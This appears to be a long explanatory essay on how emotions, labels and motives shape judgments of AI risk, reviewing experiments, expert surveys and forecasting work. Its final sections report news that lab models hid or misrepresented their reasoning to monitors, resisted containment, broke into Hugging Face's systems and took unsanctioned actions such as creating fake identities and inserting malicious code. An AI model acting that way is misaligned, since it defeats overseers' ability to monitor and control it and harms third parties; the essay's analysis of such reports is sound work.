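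For the crossed experiments, Pauketat and colleagues report a different statistic, partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. For autonomy it was 0.01 (1%) in the third experiment and 0.003 (0.3%) in the fourth. These shares can make an effect look smaller than it is, because they depend on the square of the difference between the groups. The first experiment's effect of 0.28 would account for only about 2% of the variation. So the effect of autonomy shrank little between the first experiment and the third, and then fell by more than half in the fourth.

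In the second experiment, participants saw the sentient Corion as more harmful than the non-sentient one, apparently because they assumed that a machine with moods would act on them. They also rated it about 37 points more autonomous on a scale from 0 to 100, although the text had described only its senses and moods. The later experiments stated whether Corion was autonomous, so readers had less to assume, and sentience no longer had a clear effect on perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues favour this explanation, and exploratory analyses of the fourth experiment gave it some support. They also note that the third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, which may have changed how people react to such descriptions.

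Sentience may still have had a small effect where the result is "none clear". Even with 1,451 people, an effect as small as that of autonomy in the fourth experiment could easily have gone unnoticed.

The paper lists 114 people in the fourth experiment's "neither" group as failing an attention check, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 14, the only number that makes the paper's totals add up. In the other groups, 9, 22 and 21 people failed. A real count of 114 would be a serious problem, because losing many more people from one group can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

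These results don't establish that people respond to danger rather than to a blurred line between humans and machines, because autonomy involves both. A machine that sets its own goals is harder to control, and it also has something people think of as distinctively human. Sentience may be the weaker threat to that distinctiveness, since chickens and chimpanzees feel pain too. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people feel more threatened when non-humans have supposedly unique human capacities than when they have capacities that animals share.

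Sentience may carry some danger too. Every participant also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues could stop. A reader might reasonably expect an assistant with feelings to resent that treatment.

Like the damage scale for androids, the harm scale mixes realistic and symbolic threats, as Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments do show that readers find it hard to separate sentience from autonomy, and that researchers who vary only one can mistakenly attribute the other's effect to it.

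### Whose interests the machine serves

Another set of experiments independently varied autonomy and a fact that has little to do with human uniqueness. In four studies with 1,897 participants, *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) examined belief in conspiracy theories about AI, such as the theory that governments or companies use it to control society.

The first was a survey of 300 Americans. Those who thought AI was more autonomous tended to believe more of the conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.32), and those who thought its interests matched people's tended to believe fewer (−0.19). Belief in the theories was barely related to how intelligent they thought AI was (0.09). If wounded pride in human intelligence were the main source of suspicion, one would expect that last correlation to be stronger.

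The other three studies were experiments. Participants read about ShopWise, which recommends products in a shopping app, or ChatBanker, which answers questions in a banking app. The descriptions varied in whether the AI needed the user's instructions or input, and in whether it served the user's interests or those of the company behind it. The table shows average belief in conspiracy theories about the app on a seven-point scale.

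| Experiment | People | Less autonomous | More autonomous | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, United States | 400 | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| ChatBanker, United States | 400 | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| ShopWise, United States and China | 797 | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both facts had an effect every time, but every average stayed below the neutral point of 4, so participants on the whole still disagreed with the theories. The effects were larger than those in the Corion experiments, probably because Zhao and colleagues asked about the app participants had just read about rather than AI in general.

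The result about whose interests the app serves is more useful to an assessor. Participants grew more suspicious when they learned that an app worked for the company, although that fact does not make the app more like a person. This suspicion was sensible, because an app that works for someone else is more likely to use your data against you. But participants' further belief that the app exists to control society went well beyond what they had read, so a reaction can begin with a real sign of danger and still end in a poorly supported conclusion.

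The result for autonomy is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues say they conveyed the threat from autonomy through privacy issues, so the autonomous apps may have seemed more intrusive as well as more independent. In the ChatBanker experiment, the autonomy text raised people's ratings of the app's autonomy by only about half a point, but raised conspiracy beliefs by just as much. That would be surprising if the text had worked only by making the app seem more autonomous.

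Participants also confused the two facts, as with Corion. In the first ShopWise experiment, they rated the app as more autonomous when it served the company (4.32) than when it served users (3.51). This didn't happen with ChatBanker, yet the main results were much the same, so the confusion probably doesn't explain them.

### Same picture, different label

In a *label-swap experiment*, two groups judge the same material, but one believes it comes from an AI and the other believes it comes from a human. Any difference between their judgments must therefore come from what they believe about the source.

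Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, did this with pictures. Of their 470 American participants, 316 saw one of three images made with the AI program Midjourney (a woman in a street, a river landscape or a castle in the clouds), and the rest saw no picture. Half of the viewers read that an AI had made the image, and the other half read that it was by Mika J. Baker, a fictional artist.

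The AI label lowered appreciation of the same pictures from 4.93 to 4.32 on a seven-point scale, about half a standard deviation. But it didn't make people feel more threatened by AI. Realistic threat averaged 4.59 with the AI label and 4.50 with the human label, while identity threat averaged 3.73 and 3.75. People who saw no picture gave nearly the same answers. So the lower appreciation doesn't show that viewers felt their humanity was under attack.

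Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, got a different result with a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop. They varied the video's label and quality independently, so each of the 138 participants, nearly all Italian, saw a good or a faulty video and believed that it came from an AI or a professional video maker.

| Average rating (seven-point scale) | AI label | Human label | Clear difference? |
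|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions | 2.65 | 1.88 | Yes |
| Identity threat | 4.20 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Realistic threat | Not clearly higher | Not clearly lower | No |

The video's quality had no clear effect on any of these. People reacted about as badly to AI when the video was good as when it was faulty, which suggests that the source, not its mistakes, bothered them.

The design has several weaknesses. The faults in the two faulty videos were not equivalent, because the AI video showed the ball passing through the rim in a physically impossible way, while the human video was shaky and pixelated. Participants also had to report how they felt about knowing who had made the video, which directed their attention to the label just before they answered the questions about threat. Gabbiadini and colleagues dropped 37 of 175 people for misremembering who had made the video, and those who remembered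 may have been the ones who cared about it.

An effect on identity threat as large as the one in the basketball study would probably have shown up among the 316 people who saw pictures. Perhaps AI video was more unsettling because it was newer, or perhaps the question about emotions led to the different results. The evidence that an AI label by itself raises identity threat will remain weak until someone repeats the basketball study with more people and more neutral questions.

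The evidence that people like AI's creative work less is much stronger. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Readers rated poems and stories lower when they believed an AI had written or helped write them. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news release from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. Giving the AI human traits or presenting it as a collaborator didn't reliably reduce the penalty. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

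The penalty seems to come mainly from readers finding the writing less authentic. Two of the experiments also measured identity threat, which did not explain the lower ratings.

AI models can also prefer writing that is labelled as human. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book that retells one trivial incident in many styles. Judges compared literary passages with no labels, true labels or false ones. The bias towards passages labelled as human was 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among AI models. The models may have picked up the bias from human writing, but they were not defending their own humanity. An assessor therefore can't treat a label effect as proof of identity threat.

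People's ratings may also differ from what they do. In an experiment with 654 participants, Abel, of Bowdoin College, found that an AI label lowered ratings of a short story but did not reduce the time people spent reading it, or the money and work they would give to finish reading it. This was true even of participants who said they valued human writing more.

Nikolova and colleagues did find a change in behaviour, which they describe in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*. They showed 3,628 Americans and Dutch people three slogans that encouraged drinking water. Those who thought AI had written the slogans rated them as less creative and less persuasive, and were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own. They also found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. These effects are relevant to the worry that AI will discourage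 people from making things, but not to whether it will injure anyone.

### When it makes sense to prefer a human

A label is useful evidence when the judge can't check the work, so not every label effect is a bias. Suppose a doctor who reads no Polish has to choose between two Polish dosing sheets, one from a human translator and one from the translation program. If the program makes serious errors on 5 sheets in 10,000 and the translator on 2, the doctor should prefer the translator's sheet, even if the two turn out to be identical. If the error rates are reversed, preferring the translator's sheet puts patients at greater risk.

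Showing people an audited error rate, as in the test with the benefits page, can help reveal whether they are guessing at hidden errors. If they still prefer the human when both labels carry the same rate, they may not believe the audit, or they may care about something else. A patient may want a translator who can answer questions and whom the hospital can hold responsible for a mistake. Part of a condolence letter's value to the family is knowing that somebody took the trouble to write it, so two letters with the same words can differ in value.

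Most label-swap experiments, which credit the same work to an AI or a person, measure how much people like a picture or a story. To study judgments of danger, an assessor could show people a dosing sheet with a missing "not" and attribute it to either a translation program or a human translator. A higher danger rating for the program might be justified, because it may repeat the mistake in every hospital that uses it, while the translator may have made the mistake only because they were tired. The assessor should therefore ask separately about the danger from this sheet and from the next 10,000 sheets by the same author. The label shouldn't affect the first answer much, but it could reasonably affect the second.

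### A two-by-two design to copy

An assessor can adapt these methods to test judgments of a particular AI system. The assessor varies the evidence of danger (weak or strong) independently of the system's human-likeness (low or high), and measures both people's general worry and how likely they think a named harm is.

For the hospital's translation program, the named harm could be that a translation error seriously injures at least one patient by the end of 2027. Participants read that an audit of 10,000 dosing sheets found either 1 serious error (weak evidence) or 20 (strong evidence). They also read how the program answers the hospital's telephone, either with a recorded menu (low human-likeness) or with a warm voice that most callers take for a person's (high human-likeness).

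The human-likeness text must have no bearing on the named harm. Graceful condolence letters would be a poor choice, because they suggest that the program is good with words and so may make fewer translation errors. The telephone voice is irrelevant to dosing errors but would be highly relevant to telephone fraud. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) treats people's tendency to see AI as human as a hazard in itself. An assessor who studies fraud or emotional dependence can't use a human voice as the harmless feature.

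Changing the wording of a description can also make an AI seem more or less human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used edited descriptions of AI systems in which the AI was either "crafting" content or "producing" it, and either did so itself or was a tool people used to do so. An assessor could safely copy the change of verb. Copying the presentation of the AI as an agent would be riskier, because it also suggests that nobody is supervising the AI, which is relevant to how dangerous it is.

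Before the main study, the assessor should show the two telephone descriptions to a separate group and ask how many errors they would expect in 10,000 sheets. If the answers differ, the wording needs to change. This check matters because readers in the Corion experiments inferred a great deal of autonomy from a text about feelings.

Suppose 2,000 people take part, 500 for each version. They rate their worry about the program from 0 to 100 and estimate the probability of the named harm as a percentage. These are hypothetical averages.

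| Version | Worry (0–100) | Probability of the named harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded menu, weak evidence | 40 | 10% |
| Recorded menu, strong evidence | 55 | 22% |
| Human voice, weak evidence | 48 | 11% |
| Human voice, strong evidence | 63 | 23% |

The assessor finds the effect of the evidence by comparing the versions that differ only in the audit result. Stronger evidence raises worry by 15 points with both the recorded menu (55 − 40) and the human voice (63 − 48), and it raises the probability by 12 percentage points in both cases. So these people do respond to evidence of danger.

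The human voice raises people's worry by 8 points whether the evidence is weak (48 − 40) or strong (63 − 55), but raises the probability they estimate by 1 percentage point. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points for worry and 20 for probability, the margins of error are about ±2.2 and ±1.8. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference in worry but could easily explain the difference in probability.

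People who read about the human voice are more worried, but they don't think a patient is much more likely to be injured. Even if the 1 point is real, it can explain only a little of the extra worry. The audit raised worry by 15 points and probability by 12, or 1.25 points of worry for each percentage point. At that rate, a 1-point rise in probability would add 1.25 points of worry and leave nearly 7 unexplained. (The calculation assumes that the audit result affects worry only by changing the probability.)

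The remaining 7 points look like a reaction to the human voice itself, but the voice may have made people think of a different harm. For example, a participant may worry that criminals will use such a voice to trick patients out of their money, and answers about dosing errors wouldn't show this. The assessor should check for this by asking people what they were worried about or by adding a second probability question, about fraud. A few questions about distinctiveness threat would also help if they come at the end, where they can't influence the other answers.

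Other results would call for different conclusions. If the voice also raised people's probability estimates by 8 points, they would be treating it as evidence about dosing errors, either because unease had affected their estimates or because they had made an inference that the separate group didn't reveal. If the voice lowered their estimates, it would be falsely reassuring them. A warm voice may make a program seem careful, and patients who trust it for that reason may not check their sheets. If the voice added 2 points of worry when the evidence was weak but 14 when it was strong, the average would still be 8, but the voice would mainly be making an existing danger more alarming.

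The 8-point effect of human-likeness and the 15-point effect of evidence depend on the descriptions that the assessor chose to compare. An audit that found 200 serious errors would probably have raised worry by more than 15 points, and a robot with a human face might have raised it by more than 8. The two numbers therefore don't show that human-likeness matters about half as much as evidence in people's judgments of AI.

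The assessor also can't tell how much of anyone's total worry comes from unease. People who read about the recorded menu and the nearly faultless audit still rated their worry at 40 on average. Some may have been thinking of the one serious error, others of their jobs or a film they had seen. All four groups had such thoughts, so the assessor can't identify them by comparing the groups.

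## Testing experts and insiders by the same standard

The hospital could also ask an expert how dangerous its translation program is. The engineer who built it knows far more about its errors than any patient does, but she also owns shares in the company that sells it and is proud of her work. Either could bias her estimate despite her knowledge, so an assessor has to check whether experts' estimates of danger depend on such things too. Psychologists ran that check on toxicologists more than thirty years ago.

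### Toxicologists and their employers

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of a 1992 article, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic compared 170 members of the Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Training helped the toxicologists. They knew that a chemical's harm depends on the dose, while many residents thought even a small exposure to a toxic substance was almost certain to cause harm. Fewer than half of the residents recognised that contact with a carcinogen doesn't make a person likely to get cancer.

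But the toxicologists disagreed sharply about whether animal tests, the main method of their field, can predict harm to people. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident in animal tests in general, but tended to be less confident that a result applied to people when a test found evidence that a chemical causes cancer. Members of the public were divided about animal tests, but their trust rose greatly when they heard that a test had found such evidence. Industry toxicologists and the public both seem to have judged animal tests partly by their results.

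An industry toxicologist could defend this by pointing out that laboratories often give animals very high doses, so a tumour may be weak evidence about ordinary exposure, while the absence of tumours is reassuring. But university toxicologists know about high doses too, so the argument doesn't explain why the groups differ. Salaries may not explain the difference either, since people who already think chemicals are fairly safe may be happier to work for a company that makes them. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995), a similar survey in Canada, found that toxicologists' technical judgments were related to their gender and worldview as well as their employer.

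Experts could have biases of this kind and still be more accurate than everyone else. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies comparing the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately, or even differently. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic ways that affect how people judge risk, so nobody could tell what expertise had contributed.

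Experts may still have an advantage despite the lack of evidence for one, because hardly anyone before 2002 had compared their answers with the truth. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) knew of only one earlier study that had. Its 15 experts came closer than members of the public to the true number of deaths each year from various causes. In their own test, they found that underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, and university students were both quite good at ranking lethal events by how likely they are.

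Researchers could score those answers against yearly records of deaths from heart disease and car crashes. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. An AI researcher knows how the systems work, which helps in judging whether a proposed mechanism is plausible, but, like the hospital translator, has no experience of AI causing human extinction.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

The academics in Brauner and colleagues' German survey saw less risk in AI on average than the public did, but specialists are deeply split. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe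 is overblown. People in the other see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can take a risk seriously and still think that others exaggerate it.

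Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent systems with very different goals to adopt the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. A program told to translate every dosing sheet in the hospital can't finish if someone unplugs it, and the same is true of a program told to do almost anything else. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives this as the share who had "heard of" it, but that share was larger, since 37% knew at least a little about it.)

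At first sight, the averages for different kinds of expert resemble the toxicologists' results. The scale runs from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
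| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers' answers stand out, but they probably come from only seven people, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7). Most of these researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14, and with so few people, the gap of 0.3 between industry and academics on the first statement could easily be due to chance. Industry staff also disagreed most with the claim that safety work wastes time, which would be surprising if their pay made them dismiss safety.

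A much larger survey seems to show that few AI researchers worry most about existential risk. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They found that 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of the researchers gave answers about existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

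Other surveys asked for a probability, and the answers differ again.

| Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| 111 experts (Field) | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | The probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median of 5% |
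| The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60% |

The wording of the questions alone could produce most of the differences between the first three rows. Consider a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe us out and is certain that it already spreads lies. She could honestly name misinformation as her greatest worry, agree that her colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe, and answer "5%" when asked for a number. The Harvard result owes more to who attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection in the audience, and also mentions the two years of AI progress between the surveys and small changes to the question.

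Each way of asking has critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. O’Donovan and colleagues add that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk.

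Their own survey deserves the same scrutiny. An open question doesn't suggest extinction to respondents, but someone still has to sort the answers. The team filed "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety", not existential risk. It also had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%). An answer could belong to several categories, so the share of researchers whose main worry was in this area lies between 4% and about 10%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the language of existential risk grew out of a "Silicon Valley ideology". The team may still have sorted the answers fairly, but its members have opinions on the matter, just as the staff of AI Impacts do.

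Karanam also reports that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry, so AI researchers' answers to this question did not vary with their employer as the toxicologists' did. But only about 125 people gave such an answer, which is too few to rule out a modest difference.

In both surveys, the people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and about 5% of those the London team emailed finished the questionnaire.

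### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys can show that experts disagree, but they are a poor way to find out why. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and the other two were specialists.

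For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years.

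| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

After that work, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Persuasion explained little of its fall from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

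The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the gap. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between two typical opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

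The groups disagreed mostly about the longer term. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the institute extended the period to a thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the forecasts were only 10 points apart. People who seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous may therefore disagree mainly about when it might cause harm and what kind of harm it might be.

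In making these forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither starting point is obviously a feeling presented as a reason, but the institute didn't measure dread or identity threat, and it left open the possibility that motives other than accuracy played a part.

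One result could point that way. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. They may have thought so because they want to keep their place in the group, or because they trust their peers to change their minds only for good reasons. The institute favours the second explanation.

Opponents in other fields rarely convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The forecasters' reluctance to change their views is therefore weak evidence that feelings about AI in particular kept them from being persuaded.

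### Whether fear comes from ignorance

Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Of the experts who were familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always switch a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts. Sceptics often assume instead that worry about AI comes mostly from ignorance. If that were true, an assessor could simply give the best-informed people the most weight.

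People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, though, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. Similarly, people who can explain what "Mercury in retrograde" means are more likely than average to believe in astrology. In a small experiment, Field gave each expert one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news story that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. The experts' views hardly changed, whichever text they read. A few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

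Among the general public, more knowledge can go with more fear. TU Darmstadt's *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026) describes a representative survey of more than 2,000 people, published in August. Around 43% of those with very good knowledge of AI expected that it could soon take over their work. People who produce texts, analyses or computer code were also more worried than those who have to be physically present for their work. A programmer is likely to know a lot about AI and to have a job that AI can do, so having such a job may explain some of the link between knowledge and fear, in which case the fear would be quite reasonable.

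In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel tested people's knowledge of AI with factual questions and found that those who knew less were generally more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the knowledgeable ones.

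Tully and colleagues favor awe as the explanation. When AI does something that seems to require human qualities, such as judging how funny a joke is, people who don't know how it works find it magical and want to use it. For tasks that don't seem to require them, the pattern reversed. Blurring the line between people and machines can therefore attract some people even though it threatens others, so an assessor should be as wary of awe as of dread.

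Tully and colleagues also found that people who knew more about AI feared it less. This seems to contradict the German result, but the studies measured different kinds of knowledge and fear.

| Study | People who know more about | Tend to have |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Concepts from AI safety research | More concern about catastrophe |
| TU Darmstadt | How AI works and what it can do | More fear for their jobs |
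| Tully and colleagues | AI in general, by a factual test | Less fear of AI, but also less wish to use it |

A software developer could fit all three rows. She may expect to lose her job, believe a machine takeover is pure fiction, and then change her mind about the takeover after two years of safety research. So an assessor who hears that someone "understands AI" should ask which part they understand and whether it bears on the harm in question.

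### The motives each side sees in the other

When knowledge doesn't settle an argument, people often question their opponents' motives. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman writes that people working towards superintelligence see it as both a "Holy Grail" and "a cool doomsday scenario". This comes close to accusing them of self-importance.

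Others suspect a financial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI don't let outsiders download their main models, and they stand to gain if governments tighten the rules on models that anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

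People worried about AI risk also offer diagnoses of those they disagree with. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, titled a paper about the sceptics "AI Risk Denialism". Field compares scepticism about AI safety with the scepticism about climate science that delayed action on warming. When OpenAI joined the calls to slow AI development, the New York politician Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

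Sacks has argued that commercial interest leads AI companies to talk up the danger, while Bores has argued that it leads one of them to resist being checked for it. Both could be true. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how the two companies, while preparing to sell shares to the public, had to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. If commercial interest can explain any statement a company makes, it doesn't help an assessor decide which statements to believe.

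### A symmetry test

For any judge of AI risk, worried or calm, an assessor can ask whether the same motive would discredit the opposite conclusion and whether the judge's view changes with evidence.

Suppose the engineer who owns shares in the translation company would call the program safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 70% of the time if it were dangerous. She is then only about 1.4 times (95/70) as likely to call it safe if it is safe as she is if it is dangerous. If the assessor starts with a 50% probability of danger, the engineer's reassurance should lower it only to 42%. But she would call the program dangerous 30% of the time if it were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe, so a warning from her should raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

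Her shares therefore discredit her reassurance but make a warning from her more believable. Other motives have no such direction. Pride might lead her to insist that her program is safe, or to boast that it is powerful enough to be dangerous. If an assessor can't say which answer a motive favours, it is no reason to discount one answer more than the other. (Even a motive with a clear direction only weakens a person's word as evidence and doesn't make what the person says false.)

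To answer the second question, the assessor can ask judges in advance what would change their minds, in either direction, and then check whether it does. The industry toxicologists did badly by this standard because they became less confident in a kind of test when it produced an unwelcome result. The Portland residents did no better, since an alarming result was enough to make them trust a test.

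In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman argues against a prediction by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Both men are mathematicians with an obvious stake in denying this, yet they came to opposite conclusions, so the stake alone can't explain Klainerman's view.

Klainerman complains, among other things, that such predictions demoralise young mathematicians. That is a reason to be careful about making them, but it doesn't affect whether they are true. Klainerman's stronger argument is that proving theorems, even famous ones, doesn't establish that AI can invent new concepts and theories. This suggests that an AI system producing a theory that mathematicians adopt and build on ought to change Klainerman's mind. If that happened and Klainerman then demanded some further achievement,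 the assessor would have reason to suspect that the objection didn't rest on evidence.

### The fears of lab employees

The test is more useful where outsiders can't see the evidence for themselves. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors.

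These employees have more financial reason to keep quiet than to speak. Anyone who owns shares in an AI company stands to lose money if it can't sell its best product, and the sources fear that executives will choose profits over safety. As with the engineer's shares, this means their warnings should count for more than reassurances from colleagues in the same position. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described some insiders leaving AI companies in protest in February. Quitting a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right.

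Other motives could favour a warning. Believing they have built something too dangerous to release can make people feel important, and a safety researcher's career depends on there being a danger to study. But an employee who said the models were under control could feel just as important, as one of the few people able to control them. These motives are a reason for some caution about both warnings and reassurances, and they don't explain why the sources expressed alarm.

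There is also some evidence that insiders' views respond to events. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the incident had begun a broader shift in thinking at the AI labs. An AI system breaking into another company is clear evidence of a danger of losing control, so it should have changed people's minds. A harder test would be whether a long run of successful containment would reassure the same people.

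The word "many" is the weakest part of the report, because two dozen sources can't establish what share of two large workforces is afraid, and employees who think the models are fine have little reason to talk to a journalist about it. Some of the sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The existence of unreleased models is not in itself a sign of danger. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

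The same questions apply to the companies' replies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Neither spokesperson denied in these statements that the models are hard to control, although a denial would have pleased investors. But both companies want governments to think of them as careful, so a cautious reply goes against their interests less than it seems to.

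People with no shares in either company can check some of the claims, so an assessor doesn't have to decide who is more sincere. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into a public software project. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests there were. The best questions for an employee, whether frightened or calm, are therefore how many test runs there were, in how many of them a model got past its limits, and what it did next. Employees should give the same answers to these questions even if they disagree about everything else.

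## Estimating the risk in ways that depend less on feeling

Even honest answers to such questions have to be interpreted before they yield an estimate of risk. If an employee reports that a model got past its limits in 3 of 2,000 test runs, someone still has to judge what that implies for the hospitals and companies that will use it. Dread, awe or hurt pride can sway that judgment as easily as they sway a patient's rating. No procedure removes the influence of feeling entirely, but several reduce it or make it easier to spot.

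### Asking for odds instead of worry

The simplest change is to stop asking people how worried they are and ask how likely a named event is, with the victims, harm and date written down as in the translator's entry. The two questions can get different answers even from specialists. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put both to a panel of AI risk experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth of 24 risks when the experts picked their top concerns, but 20th when they estimated how severe the harm would be. (Part of the gap may come from who answered. Everyone could pick any risk as a concern, but experts estimated severity only for risks they knew well.)

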